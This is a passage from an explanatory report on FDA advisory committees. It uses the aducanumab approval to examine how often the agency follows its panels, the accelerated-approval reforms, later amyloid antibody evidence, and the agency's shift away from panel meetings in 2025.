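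The vote also indirectly affected Medicare coverage. It helped push the FDA from ordinary to accelerated approval, which put aducanumab under Medicare's stricter rule ten months later. How much difference this made is unclear, because Medicare's January proposal would have restricted the drug whichever route the FDA had used. Still, restricting the drug would have been more awkward for Medicare if the FDA had formally found that it helped patients.

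The drug's price alone might have been enough to start the congressional inquiry. House committee staff found that Biogen expected the drug to cost Medicare about $12 billion a year. The lopsided vote and the three resignations gave the staff a reason to investigate the FDA as well as the company.

### The trial that never finished

In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end ENVISION, the confirmatory trial the FDA had required. It gave financial reasons and moved the money for aducanumab to its other Alzheimer's treatments. Existing patients could get the drug until November.

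This is the worst part of the outcome, because the panel and the FDA had both wanted another trial. Medicare was willing to pay for the drug within the trial, but a company with almost no sales of the drug had little reason to fund several more years of research. The payers' refusal spared patients the risks of an unproven drug, but it probably also helped end the research that could have shown whether the drug worked.

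If the FDA had rejected the drug and asked for a third trial, Biogen might still have abandoned the trial. But it would at least have had to finish the trial before selling the drug.

### The 2022 reforms of accelerated approval

Congress tightened accelerated approval in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on 29 December 2022. The controversy over aducanumab may well have helped the law pass, but the House committees' report on the drug cannot have prompted it, because the report was published the same day.

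The Act lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. By the date of approval, the agency must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Sponsors must report progress about every six months. The Act also made it illegal under the drug statute for them to fail to pursue the trial diligently. It created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug and a council of senior officials to keep the FDA's use of accelerated approval consistent.

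These changes fit the aducanumab case fairly well, since the drug's confirmatory trial had not begun when the FDA approved it. But the FDA may still approve a drug before such a trial starts, and the Act does not require it to consult a panel when it switches to accelerated approval late in a review.

Early results from the FDA's new withdrawal procedure are encouraging but limited. The agency first used it on Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug, and finished in February 2024, about seven months after proposing the withdrawal. Under the old procedure, it had needed two and a half years to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Pepaxto was an easy test, though, because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States. In January 2025, the agency issued draft guidance that a trial generally counts as under way only once patients have started to enrol.

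Lecanemab shows how the pathway can work when a drug's large trial reports before accelerated approval. The FDA granted that approval in January 2023 and converted it to ordinary approval six months later. The trial had begun years before the Act, so the Act doesn't explain the timing.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

The panel that had rejected the case for aducanumab later supported both amyloid antibodies that followed it. In June 2023, six members voted unanimously that lecanemab's trial had confirmed a benefit to patients. In June 2024, eleven members voted unanimously that donanemab was effective and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA gave each drug ordinary approval the following month. Medicare covers such drugs if the patient's doctor takes part in a registry, according to AHA's *CMS announces new details on plan to cover new Alzheimer’s drugs*.

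The size of the benefit might suggest that the panel had simply become more lenient. On the 18-point scale used in EMERGE, lecanemab slowed decline by 0.45 points compared with placebo, against 0.39 for aducanumab. A patient could hardly notice the 0.06-point difference between the two drugs.

The strength of the evidence was very different. Lecanemab's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.67, so the standard error was about 0.44 ÷ 3.92 = 0.11, and the result was

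0.45 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 4 standard errors

in the drug's favour. A useless drug would do that well in about 1 trial in 30,000. For EMERGE's result the figure is about 1 in 170, and EMERGE had a failed twin. The panel's votes on the two drugs are therefore consistent.

The later trials also bear on whether aducanumab worked. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) compiles figures on how much plaque each drug removed. Plaque is measured in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 of a patient with Alzheimer's dementia.

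| Drug and trial | Plaque removed, compared with placebo (centiloids) | Patients who ended below the amyloid cut-off | Slowing of decline (points out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 64.2 | 48% | 0.39 |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 53.5 | 31% | None |
| Lecanemab | 59.1 | 67% | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | 88.2 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Gantenerumab, two trials | 66.4 and 56.5 | 28% and 27% | No significant benefit |

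(The donanemab figures are for patients with low or medium levels of tau. The gantenerumab scans came at 116 weeks, later than the others, and the cut-offs differ somewhat between drugs.)

Aducanumab removed about as much plaque as lecanemab, which makes it more plausible that aducanumab helped patients a little. But gantenerumab removed about as much as either and failed. The share of patients who ended below the plaque cut-off fits the results better, since the three trials with the lowest shares all failed. If that share is what matters, ENGAGE failed because too few patients had their plaque cleared, which is close to what Biogen argued in 2020. But this explanation was found after the fact in a handful of trials, and the panel was right to be wary of such explanations.

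### The 2026 Cochrane review

In April 2026 the Italian neurologist Francesco Nonino and colleagues published a review of the whole class of anti-amyloid antibodies for Cochrane, which is known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. They judged the effect on memory, thinking and the severity of dementia after 18 months to be "trivial", and the effect on everyday functioning "small at best", according to Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*.

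Because the trials used different scales, the reviewers expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For cognition, the drugs did better than placebo by 0.11 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16), or about 0.85 points on a common memory and thinking test. For dementia severity, the difference was 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24), or about 0.29 points on the scale used in EMERGE. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 means a random treated patient does better than a random patient on placebo about 53 per cent of the time. Scans showed brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 treated patients and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo.

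Specialists quickly objected, mostly to the pooling of results from different antibodies. Frederiksen, Boada and colleagues (2026), in *Class-level aggregation obscures clinically relevant heterogeneity in anti-amyloid antibody trials*, argued that failed early antibodies had diluted the results for the two drugs now in use, and asked Cochrane to consider withdrawing the review. Seven of the twelve declared ties to drug companies, while the Cochrane reviewers declared no commercial conflicts. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, made a similar case. Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, added that 18 months may be too short for the benefits of clearing plaque to appear.

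Nonino and colleagues replied that they had also analysed each antibody separately, and that none reached the usual thresholds for a difference that matters to patients. Cochrane's editors stood by the review. *Competing values, conflicting views* (Lasserson and Sarkar, 2026), an account of the dispute, also weighs the small average benefit against the burden of repeated scans and the risk of swelling and bleeding.

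Nonino and colleagues concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful benefits. Santos and da Silva, who had no part in the review, note that four of the seven antibodies removed little plaque or cleared it incompletely. The critics are right that an average including those drugs can't show what happens when a drug does clear plaque.

The reviewers have the stronger argument about the size of the benefit. By one common estimate, the smallest difference that matters on the scale used in EMERGE is about 1 point for people with mild cognitive impairment and 2 points for those with mild dementia. Lecanemab's effect of 0.45 points and donanemab's of 0.67 are below both thresholds. The thresholds are contestable, since researchers derived them from drugs that ease symptoms, and a drug that slows the disease might do more good over time. In follow-up studies by the sponsors, patients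 who started either drug early continued to do better than those who started late. But many patients were not followed for the full three years, so this is weak evidence that the benefit grows.

Other assessors of lecanemab and donanemab have disagreed. The European Medicines Agency first opposed both drugs, then supported authorising them for patients with no more than one copy of the APOE ε4 gene variant. In England, the body that advises the health service on value for money recommended against both in a 2025 draft, then reopened its assessment after appeals.

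### Was the panel right?

The panel found that the evidence for aducanumab was insufficient, a weaker claim than saying the drug doesn't work. Lecanemab's success doesn't refute that finding, nor does the Cochrane review prove it. No later trial of aducanumab has added to the evidence the panel saw, and the panel looks right on the question the FDA asked.

Whether the drug worked is still open. A statistical analysis that Santos and da Silva cite estimates that removing 10 centiloids of plaque slows decline by about 0.06 points. For the 64 centiloids in EMERGE, that implies

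6.4 × 0.06 ≈ 0.38 points,

almost exactly what the trial found. But it also implies 0.32 points for ENGAGE, whose patients saw no benefit, and it assumes that the drug affects patients only through amyloid. A fair guess is that aducanumab did slow the disease slightly, by an amount that most patients would not have noticed. Thambisetty and others on the panel had raised that second doubt in 2020.

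The FDA's best argument for overriding the panel was that delay would harm patients, though in hindsight that harm looks modest. Lecanemab, approved 19 months after aducanumab, had a similar benefit, better evidence and less brain swelling (about 13 per cent of patients, compared with 35 per cent). Nobody could have counted on that in June 2021, when most amyloid drugs had failed.

### Who was free to refuse

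The FDA could reject the panel's advice, but others did not have to follow the FDA. CMS had its own legal test, European regulators had their own statute, and hospitals could decline to stock the drug, so each could act on the doubts the panel had raised. If they had been required to follow the FDA, the vote would have produced only a public record and some embarrassment for the agency, and Biogen would have sold the drug to anyone whose doctor would prescribe it.

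Something close to that happened in Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. CMS's *Medicare Coverage Policy for Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid* (2022) explains that states generally had to cover aducanumab for patients who had Medicaid but not Medicare, because Biogen had signed the standard agreement to pay Medicaid rebates. A state could require prior authorisation or check that the treatment was medically necessary for the patient, but it could not refuse to cover the drug altogether on the grounds that ten experts had found the evidence inadequate.

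## How often the FDA follows its panels

The FDA usually follows its panels, so the aducanumab approval was not typical. Researchers who compared hundreds of votes with the agency's later actions found that it followed the panel roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The two main studies reach opposite conclusions about whether the FDA is usually stricter or more lenient than its advisers when they disagree, largely because the studies waited different lengths of time before counting the agency's actions.

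### The two main studies

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which a panel voted on a drug, device or other medical product. Of these, 271 concerned a first approval, 78 a new use for an existing product, and 27 a safety measure such as a new warning. The researchers summarized each meeting as one recommendation and checked what the FDA did within a year.

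The FDA followed 78 per cent of its panels' recommendations. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency was stricter than the panel in 62 of the 83 disagreements and more lenient in 21.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at drugs. They collected the minutes of 409 panel meetings from 2010 to 2021, then excluded meetings without a vote on a regulatory action, tied votes, and votes that a later panel had replaced. They compared 298 votes, most of those remaining, with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022. The agency had followed 88 per cent of them. It disagreed with panels about new drugs in 25 cases, and was more lenient than the panel in 20 of those.

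The gap between 78 and 88 per cent is hard to explain fully. Safety votes account for a little of it. In the earlier study, the FDA went against the panel on 13 of the 27 safety votes, and without those votes the agreement rate rises to 80 per cent. The longer wait in the later study adds perhaps another two points. The rest may come from the devices, the different years, or the choice of which vote to count. (Daval and colleagues treated a panel as favourable if it backed a drug for any use at all.)

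Other estimates for drugs are close to the higher figure. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85 per cent agreement within 12 months across 88 meetings, even though it counted ties as disagreements. The rate may have been lower earlier, since a study that Daval and colleagues cite found 72 per cent agreement for new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

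### Is the FDA stricter or more lenient than its panels?

Daval and colleagues counted the votes on new drugs at two dates, which makes it possible to see how much the date matters.

| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | On 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes followed by approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| No votes followed by non-approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
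| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

(The totals are smaller in the last column because it leaves out eight votes that later panels replaced.)

After one year, the FDA was stricter than its panel in 22 of 30 disagreements (73 per cent), almost the same as the 75 per cent in the earlier study, which also stopped at a year. By November 2022, the FDA was more lenient than its panel in 80 per cent of the disagreements, although the panels had not voted again on any of these drugs.

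Drugs with favourable votes and drugs with negative votes had both moved towards approval in the meantime. When the FDA turns down a drug that a panel liked, it often asks for more data, which many sponsors eventually supply. Of the 48 new products in the earlier study that the FDA initially refused despite a favourable vote, 29 later won approval. Sponsors also return with better evidence for drugs that received a negative vote. Among approved drugs, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote.

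Counting approvals years after the vote exaggerates how often the FDA overrules a negative vote. If a panel finds the evidence too weak and the FDA approves the drug four years later because of a new trial, it has not overruled the panel. Counting only approvals within a year of the vote is a better measure. In that time, the FDA approved 8 of 66 drugs that a panel had opposed, or 12 per cent. Aducanumab, approved seven months after its vote, belongs in that group.

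The one-year counts also make the FDA look stricter than it is. Panels vote yes much more often than no, so most disagreements would follow a yes vote even if the agency rejected both kinds of advice at the same rate. In the drug study, the FDA departed from 15 per cent of yes votes and 12 per cent of no votes within a year. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) gives rates for the earlier study of 23 per cent for favourable recommendations and 19 per cent for unfavourable ones.

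The earlier figures include votes on safety measures. In 12 of the 21 lenient decisions, the FDA failed to adopt a safety measure within a year. On approvals alone, it was stricter 61 times and more lenient only nine times, so it seems to have been more cautious than its panels in those years.

BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019) gives a plausible reason. A panel has to vote that day on the data it has, but the FDA can ask the sponsor for another analysis or trial and wait for the result. Zhang also suggests that the agency tends to avoid new actions when it is uncertain, perhaps to protect its credibility, which would explain why it is slow both to approve drugs and to add warnings to them. In the later study, which mostly allowed more time, the FDA had followed 23 of 26 safety votes.

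### What a vote reveals about the decision

An agreement rate of 88 per cent sounds high, but most drugs that reach a panel eventually get approved. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 142 of the new drugs with a yes vote and 20 of those with a no vote. Someone who ignored the panels and always predicted approval would have been right in

(142 + 20) ÷ 207 = 78 per cent of cases.

Someone who used the panels' votes to predict the FDA's decisions would have been right 88 per cent of the time and made 25 mistakes instead of 45. The improvement is real but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

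The votes were more informative about whether the FDA would approve a drug within the following year. By then it had approved only 135 of 215 drugs, so always predicting approval would have been right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the votes. A negative vote is clearly associated with a delay, often a long one, but it is a much weaker sign that the drug will never reach the market.

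Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a panel when the panel was divided. They found no such link with members' conflicts of interest, public speakers or media coverage. Officials may defer to a united panel, or some cases may be so easy that almost everyone on the panel and at the agency reaches the same answer.

### Why agreement is not influence

The panel and the FDA read the same trials, and the panel hears the agency's own reviewers before it votes. They would often agree even if officials threw the votes away unread. Suppose that each drug has a right answer, that the panel and the agency each find it 94 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree in

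0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89 per cent of cases

without either having any effect on the other.

Chaudhry and colleagues counted the votes of standing and temporary members separately, as if each group were its own panel. At 18 of the 88 meetings, or 20 per cent, one group's recommendation matched the FDA's action and the other's did not. By comparison, the FDA departed from the full panel at 15 per cent of meetings. Majorities are more erratic in groups half the size of a panel, and the researchers again counted ties as disagreements. Still, the FDA seems to disagree with its panels about as often as two groups of experts would be expected to disagree on the same difficult cases.

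Daval and colleagues list three explanations for the high agreement rate: the panels persuade the FDA, they anticipate what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA arranges the meeting to favour the decision it wants. The figures cannot show which is correct. The FDA also chooses most of the cases that go to a panel, and nobody knows how often the two would have agreed on the rest. The agreement rate is lower than it would be for drugs in general if the FDA sends the hardest cases, and higher if it sends cases where it expects support.

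Agreement rates can also miss a panel's influence. A simple tally counts aducanumab only as an override, although the vote helped push officials from ordinary to accelerated approval. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*, the FDA says it pays more attention to the reasoning behind the votes than to the totals. If that is true, a panel can change a drug's label or its next trial without changing whether the FDA approves it.

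A count can even record agreement as disagreement. One panel voted to defer a decision on using the cancer drug pembrolizumab for one type of breast cancer until further trial results came in. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use. Under the study's rules, this is a disagreement because an approval followed a negative vote, but the agency had done what its advisers recommended.

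The FDA did not take the new results back to the panel, and it seldom does. Of the 26 new drugs that eventually won approval after a negative vote, only six had gone to a second panel, and all six received a positive vote there. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review published in 2026, describes skipping a second panel as a way to avoid scrutiny before a controversial reversal. That may be true in some cases, but a second meeting also takes months, and the agency may consider one unnecessary if a new trial has clearly succeeded.

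### Eteplirsen

The closest precedent for aducanumab is eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This fatal disease destroys the muscles of boys who cannot make enough of a protein called dystrophin. Eteplirsen belongs to a group of drugs that help the body make a shortened version of the protein that partly works (NeurologyLive, 2026).

The sponsor, Sarepta, at first sought accelerated approval on the grounds that patients could walk better. FDA reviewers did not find those data reliable, and the agency directed the company towards a surrogate endpoint, the amount of dystrophin in muscle. In April 2016 the nervous-system panel, which later considered aducanumab, voted seven to three against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and eight to five against accelerated approval. One member then said he had pressed the wrong button, so the intended vote on accelerated approval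 was seven to six against.

The health department's inspector general later examined the agency's files. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reports that the review team thought the rise in dystrophin was too small to predict a benefit. The director of the drug centre disagreed, arguing that the law allowed great flexibility for a rare, fatal disease without treatments and that a refusal would leave the sponsor without money to continue its research. A senior official under the director formally disputed the decision, complaining that the director had spoken at the panel meeting and had made clear an intention to approve the drug whatever the reviewers concluded. The commissioner sided with the director, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

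Members who supported the drug mostly cited patient testimony, and three of the six were patient or consumer representatives, so the panel's scientists were more doubtful than the panel as a whole. But the vote was too narrow to settle the matter, and the FDA had at least asked the panel about the surrogate, which it did not do for aducanumab.

After approving eteplirsen over its panel's objection, the FDA cited that decision when it approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate endpoint between 2019 and 2021. One reviewer found no clear evidence that the drug under review met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Because officials can treat an override as a precedent, a panel's objection to the first drug in a class may be the only one that matters.

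Eight years after the approval, eteplirsen's confirmatory trial had not shown whether the drug worked. Two of the three similar drugs, both from Sarepta, have since missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial, according to BioPharma Dive. That supports the reviewers who doubted the surrogate, though it doesn't prove that eteplirsen is useless. Aducanumab had failed commercially because doctors and insurers refused it, but Sarepta's four Duchenne treatments brought in close to $2 billion in 2024.

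### Selinexor and the advice to wait

Selinexor is a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In 2019 the FDA asked its cancer panel whether to delay a decision on the drug until it had results from a large trial, and the panel voted eight to five to wait. Members' concerns included safety. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval that July, before it had the trial results.

Besides the mid-stage trial that the panel had considered, FDA officials used confidential early data from the large trial, supplied by its independent monitoring board. This was a reasonable basis for departing from the panel's vote, because the FDA knew more than its advisers. But outsiders could not check whether the new data justified the decision, and one panel member said the agency should have waited until the data were public.

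Brennan reports that Prasad, then an academic and a critic of the agency, objected to the 8.9 per cent death rate that the trial attributed to the drug. The patients had already tried many other treatments and had few options left, which makes both the deaths and the wait harder to judge.

### When the panel said yes

Cases where the FDA is stricter than its panel attract much less attention. In 2018 a panel voted 12 to 8 for volanesorsen, a drug for a rare disorder that causes very high levels of fat in the blood. Daval and colleagues list it among five new drugs that the FDA had not approved by November 2022 despite a positive vote. A panel also voted to keep two uses of atezolizumab, a cancer drug with accelerated approval, but the agency asked the company to withdraw them.

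Patients who might have benefited from a refused drug are hard to identify, so they seldom protest, although the drug's sponsor can appeal or submit more evidence. Refusals therefore get less publicity, which may explain why people tend to think of an override as the FDA being lax, even though the FDA is more often stricter than its panel in overrides within a year of the vote.

### Makena

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows why agreement between the FDA and its panel shouldn't be treated as a sign of success. A panel supported the drug, and the agency gave it accelerated approval in 2011. Some FDA reviewers had resisted approval through two rounds of review. The statistician was particularly concerned that there was only one trial, but accepted approval in the third round after the sponsor agreed to address most of the remaining doubts in a confirmatory trial.

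In 2019, that trial showed no benefit to patients and no effect on births before a particular week of pregnancy, the surrogate endpoint that had supported the approval. A panel then voted 9 to 7 to withdraw Makena. The sponsor refused and asked for a hearing. At the hearing in October 2022, another panel voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023.

The FDA eventually agreed with its panel every time, yet a drug that failed its confirmatory trial stayed on sale for 12 years. The first panel's advice may have been reasonable given the evidence it had, but the inspector general's account suggests that the most useful warning came from a statistician inside the agency.

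### Was aducanumab an outlier?

The FDA approves a new drug against its panel's advice about once a year. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, cites a study by Daval and colleagues that found ten such drugs among the 114 that went to a panel and were approved between 2010 and 2021. One of the ten, flibanserin, had the support of a second panel by the time it was approved. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a study of 133 meetings between 2017 and 2022, in which the agency approved a product after a negative vote only six times. Aducanumab was the only case in those six years in which the agency did not follow its nervous-system panel.

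The FDA's override of the aducanumab panel was uncommon but not unique. The vote margin was more unusual, because nobody on the panel voted yes on the last question. The votes on eteplirsen and selinexor were close, which fits the finding that disagreements between the FDA and its panels tend to follow divided votes.

To compare aducanumab with other accelerated approvals, HHS OIG reviewed the files of 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug centre had approved by this route since 1992. It had serious concerns about three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA had relied on analyses outside the sponsor's original plan. The agency's reviewers, its panel or both had raised serious objections to each of the three drugs. Missing records of meetings with the sponsor were a concern only for aducanumab.

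Three out of 24 is one in eight, but it would be a mistake to apply that rate to accelerated approvals in general. The inspector general's staff had picked ten of the drugs because people they interviewed considered them troubling, and all three problem cases came from that group. They chose the other 14 at random and found no comparable concerns. That is reassuring, within limits. If one approval in five had such problems, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 14 would be

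0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4 per cent.

A rate of one in five is therefore unlikely, but a rate of one in 20 would fit the sample quite well.

*Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015, found that disagreements among FDA staff were common. It included disputes about details of an approval, such as which patients should get the drug. The inspector general's staff looked only for reviewers who opposed approval altogether, and by that definition 21 of the 24 drugs had no disputes.

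According to Craven, the FDA does not usually explain at length why it rejected a negative vote, but it published a detailed response to the panel's concerns about aducanumab. This exception counts in the FDA's favour, and Daval and colleagues proposed the response as a model for future overrides.

Aducanumab looks like an extreme case of a rare but recurring problem. The FDA had already approved eteplirsen over the objections of its reviewers and a panel, based on a surrogate endpoint that many of them doubted. Aducanumab stood out for its combination of a lopsided vote, close work between the agency and the sponsor, and a change of question after the panel met.

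### The recommendation that the FDA refused

The HHS inspector general wanted the FDA to define triggers in advance for sending cases to the accelerated-approval council that Congress had created in 2022. The inspector general suggested three, all of which aducanumab would have met: reviewers cannot agree, a panel has significant concerns, or the sponsor relies on analyses outside its original plan.

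The FDA refused, arguing that it would be inefficient for leaders from other parts of the agency to study each application. It also pointed out that a centre director who had advised on a drug might be unable to decide a later appeal over its withdrawal, like the Pepaxto appeal that the head of the biologics centre decided. It offered instead to consult the leaders of the centre handling the application.

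The point about appeals is fair, but HHS OIG had already said that the FDA could use only some of the council's members, which would leave others free to hear an appeal. The bigger problem is that the FDA's alternative, consulting the drug centre's leaders, would have added little independent scrutiny, because the centre's director had backed approval of both eteplirsen and aducanumab. In May 2026 HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented. It closed another, on keeping better records of meetings with sponsors, as implemented.

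### The disagreements of 2025

In 2025 the FDA went against its panels in three of seven cases (43 per cent), according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after negative votes and rejected SI-6603 after a positive one. SI-6603 is condoliase, the injection whose panel included the surgeon with shares in competitors. Jefferies put the disagreement rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16 per cent, so the 2025 rate looks like a sharp increase.

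Seven cases are far too few to show a change in how often the FDA disagrees with its panels. If the true rate were still 16 per cent and the decisions were independent, the FDA would disagree in at least three of seven cases about 9 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2025 rate runs from about 10 to 82 per cent, so the true rate could be lower than before or much higher. If the FDA had agreed with its panel in one more case, the 2025 rate would have been 29 per cent instead of 43. The clearer change in 2025 was how few cases the FDA put to a panel vote.

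## How the agency controls whether a panel meets and who sits on it

When the FDA overrides a panel, anyone can compare the vote with the decision, but there is no vote if the agency never convenes the panel. Officials can also avoid unwelcome advice by choosing the members, writing the questions or taking the matter to a different group. They may have good reasons for any of these choices, but outsiders often can't tell.

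The FDA used two of these powers within a few months in 2021. In September its vaccine panel voted against authorising a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine for everyone aged 16 and over. The agency then asked the panel about people aged 65 and over and those at high risk, a question that had not been on the agenda, and the panel voted yes. In November and December, the FDA extended third doses to more people without going back to the panel. Daval and two colleagues thought there were reasonable justifications for these decisions, but objected that such flexible use of the panel left people unsure what it was for (Schneider, 2022, *FDA’s adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*).

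### Fewer meetings

The FDA consults its panels much less than it used to, although the available counts measure different things.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of drug panels | 50 (2012) | 18 (2021) |
| Drug-panel meetings on first approvals | 26 (2012) | 8 (2021) |
| Share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a panel | 55% (2010) | 6% (2021) |
| Meeting days of all FDA committees | 41 (2024) | 15 (2025) |

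The first two rows come from Daval and colleagues, and the third comes from an earlier study by the same research group. Carome (2022) cites that earlier study in *Outrage of the Month* when calling for Congress to limit the agency's discretion. From 2010 to 2021, 114 of 482 new drugs (24 per cent) went to a panel before approval, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. Approvals averaged 40 a year, so 6 per cent of a year's approvals would be two or three drugs.

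The share of approved drugs that had gone to a panel fell from 55 to 6 per cent, a steeper drop than in the number of meetings. This share leaves out drugs that went to a panel but were never approved, and it also falls if the FDA approves more drugs while holding the same number of meetings. The drop therefore somewhat exaggerates how much the panels' work declined.

Daval and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline up to 2021. The FDA may have become more selective, may have wanted to avoid the burden of preparing for meetings, or may have relied more on its own reviewers. The pandemic probably disrupted some meetings, but the agency could hold them by video. The decline continued under administrations of both parties, so it can't be attributed to one set of leaders.

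The fall in 2025 was much more sudden. The number of meeting days fell by 63 per cent, according to figures in Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, which cover panels on devices, vaccines and tobacco as well as drugs, and count a joint meeting once for each committee. The number of meetings also fell by 63 per cent, from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to the counts in Lawrence (2026), *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. For drug meetings alone, Kanter calculated a fall of 72 per cent.

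(Public Citizen's figures for earlier years look less reliable. Its table has only two meeting days for the nervous-system panel between 2020 and 2025, but that panel met on aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab in those years.)

Lawrence reports that in April the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organise the meetings, which partly explains why there were fewer meetings in 2025. The head of the drug centre also wanted fewer meetings.

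### The case against panels on single drugs

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the centre's director, said the FDA "would like to get away" from asking panels to vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he thought the meetings were redundant and took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He wanted to use committees for questions that affect many companies, such as which outcome trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy should measure. He thought meetings on single drugs were mainly useful for showing the public how the agency worked, which the FDA could now do by publishing its rejection letters.

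Sydnexis, a company with a drug for short-sightedness, complained that the FDA had cancelled a September 2025 panel a month after telling the company to prepare for it. Sydnexis said it had spent millions on consultants, mock meetings and other preparations. The agency rejected the drug in October. The health department says that companies find panels costly and slow, but several have publicly asked for one. At least three say the FDA told them to prepare for a meeting and then changed its mind.

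Tidmarsh's best argument was for asking panels general questions. Whether removing plaque predicts a benefit to patients mattered to every company with an amyloid drug, and the FDA could have asked a panel about it before any application arrived. Daval and colleagues found 82 drug-panel meetings at which members discussed matters such as trial design and approval pathways without voting on a regulatory action. The number of these meetings fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021, so the general discussions that Tidmarsh wanted had almost disappeared too.

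A meeting on a general question can't replace one on a specific drug, though. A panel on amyloid as a surrogate endpoint could have told the FDA a lot about accelerated approval, but not whether the EMERGE trial's positive result was due to chance.

Robert Califf, the former commissioner, found the reasoning about redundancy "hard to follow". He said it was extremely useful for FDA staff to hear what other experts thought before making a final decision. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, added that outside experts may ask questions that neither the company nor the agency has considered. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, pointed out that the FDA often uses panels to help settle disagreements among its staff. Outside advice is least redundant when staff disagree, as they did over aducanumab.

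Tidmarsh left the FDA in October 2025. The drug centre had five directors that year, and officials told Lawrence that the first two supported panels, Tidmarsh opposed them, Richard Pazdur supported them and Tracy Beth Høeg was sceptical. A sponsor's chance of a public hearing therefore depended partly on when its application came up.

### Rejection letters as a substitute

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" with its reasons. The agency published 89 of these letters in September 2025 and said it would release new ones as it sent them. Outsiders previously had to file freedom of information requests to see them. Critics of Tidmarsh, including Ramachandran, welcomed the change.

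Peter Lurie objected that a rejection letter explains the FDA's decision after it has been made, whereas a panel lets outsiders comment while officials can still change their minds. A more basic problem is that the FDA writes these letters only when it refuses a drug, so aducanumab's approval would not have produced one. The agency does publish its reviews of approved drugs, but also only after the decision.

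In 2025, Prasad cancelled a panel meeting on Capricor's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the FDA rejected the drug in July. The agency later published its rejection letter, and Capricor published a reply. The public could read both sides, but without the panel meeting, nobody independent had questioned either of them in public.

In March 2026 a senior FDA official held a press call, on condition of anonymity, to criticise a Huntington's disease treatment from the company UniQure. Asked about using a panel instead, the official called panels slow and costly and said that members "do not do their homework". The last complaint may have some merit, since *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, which mostly defends the panels, concedes that some members appear not to have read most of their materials. Pazdur, who spent 26 years at the FDA, wants simpler briefing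 documents, which seem a better remedy than cancelling meetings. Fernandez Lynch responded to the press call by saying that officials should put their names to their reasons or keep quiet.

### Hand-picked expert panels

The FDA began convening "expert panels" while holding fewer advisory committee meetings. By February 2026 it had held six, on talc, infant formula, hormone therapy for menopause, antidepressants in pregnancy, testosterone for men and food allergies. Makary usually moderated them with Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, according to *FDA 'Expert Panels' Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics* (Robertson, 2025). The panels resemble advisory committees but follow very different procedures.

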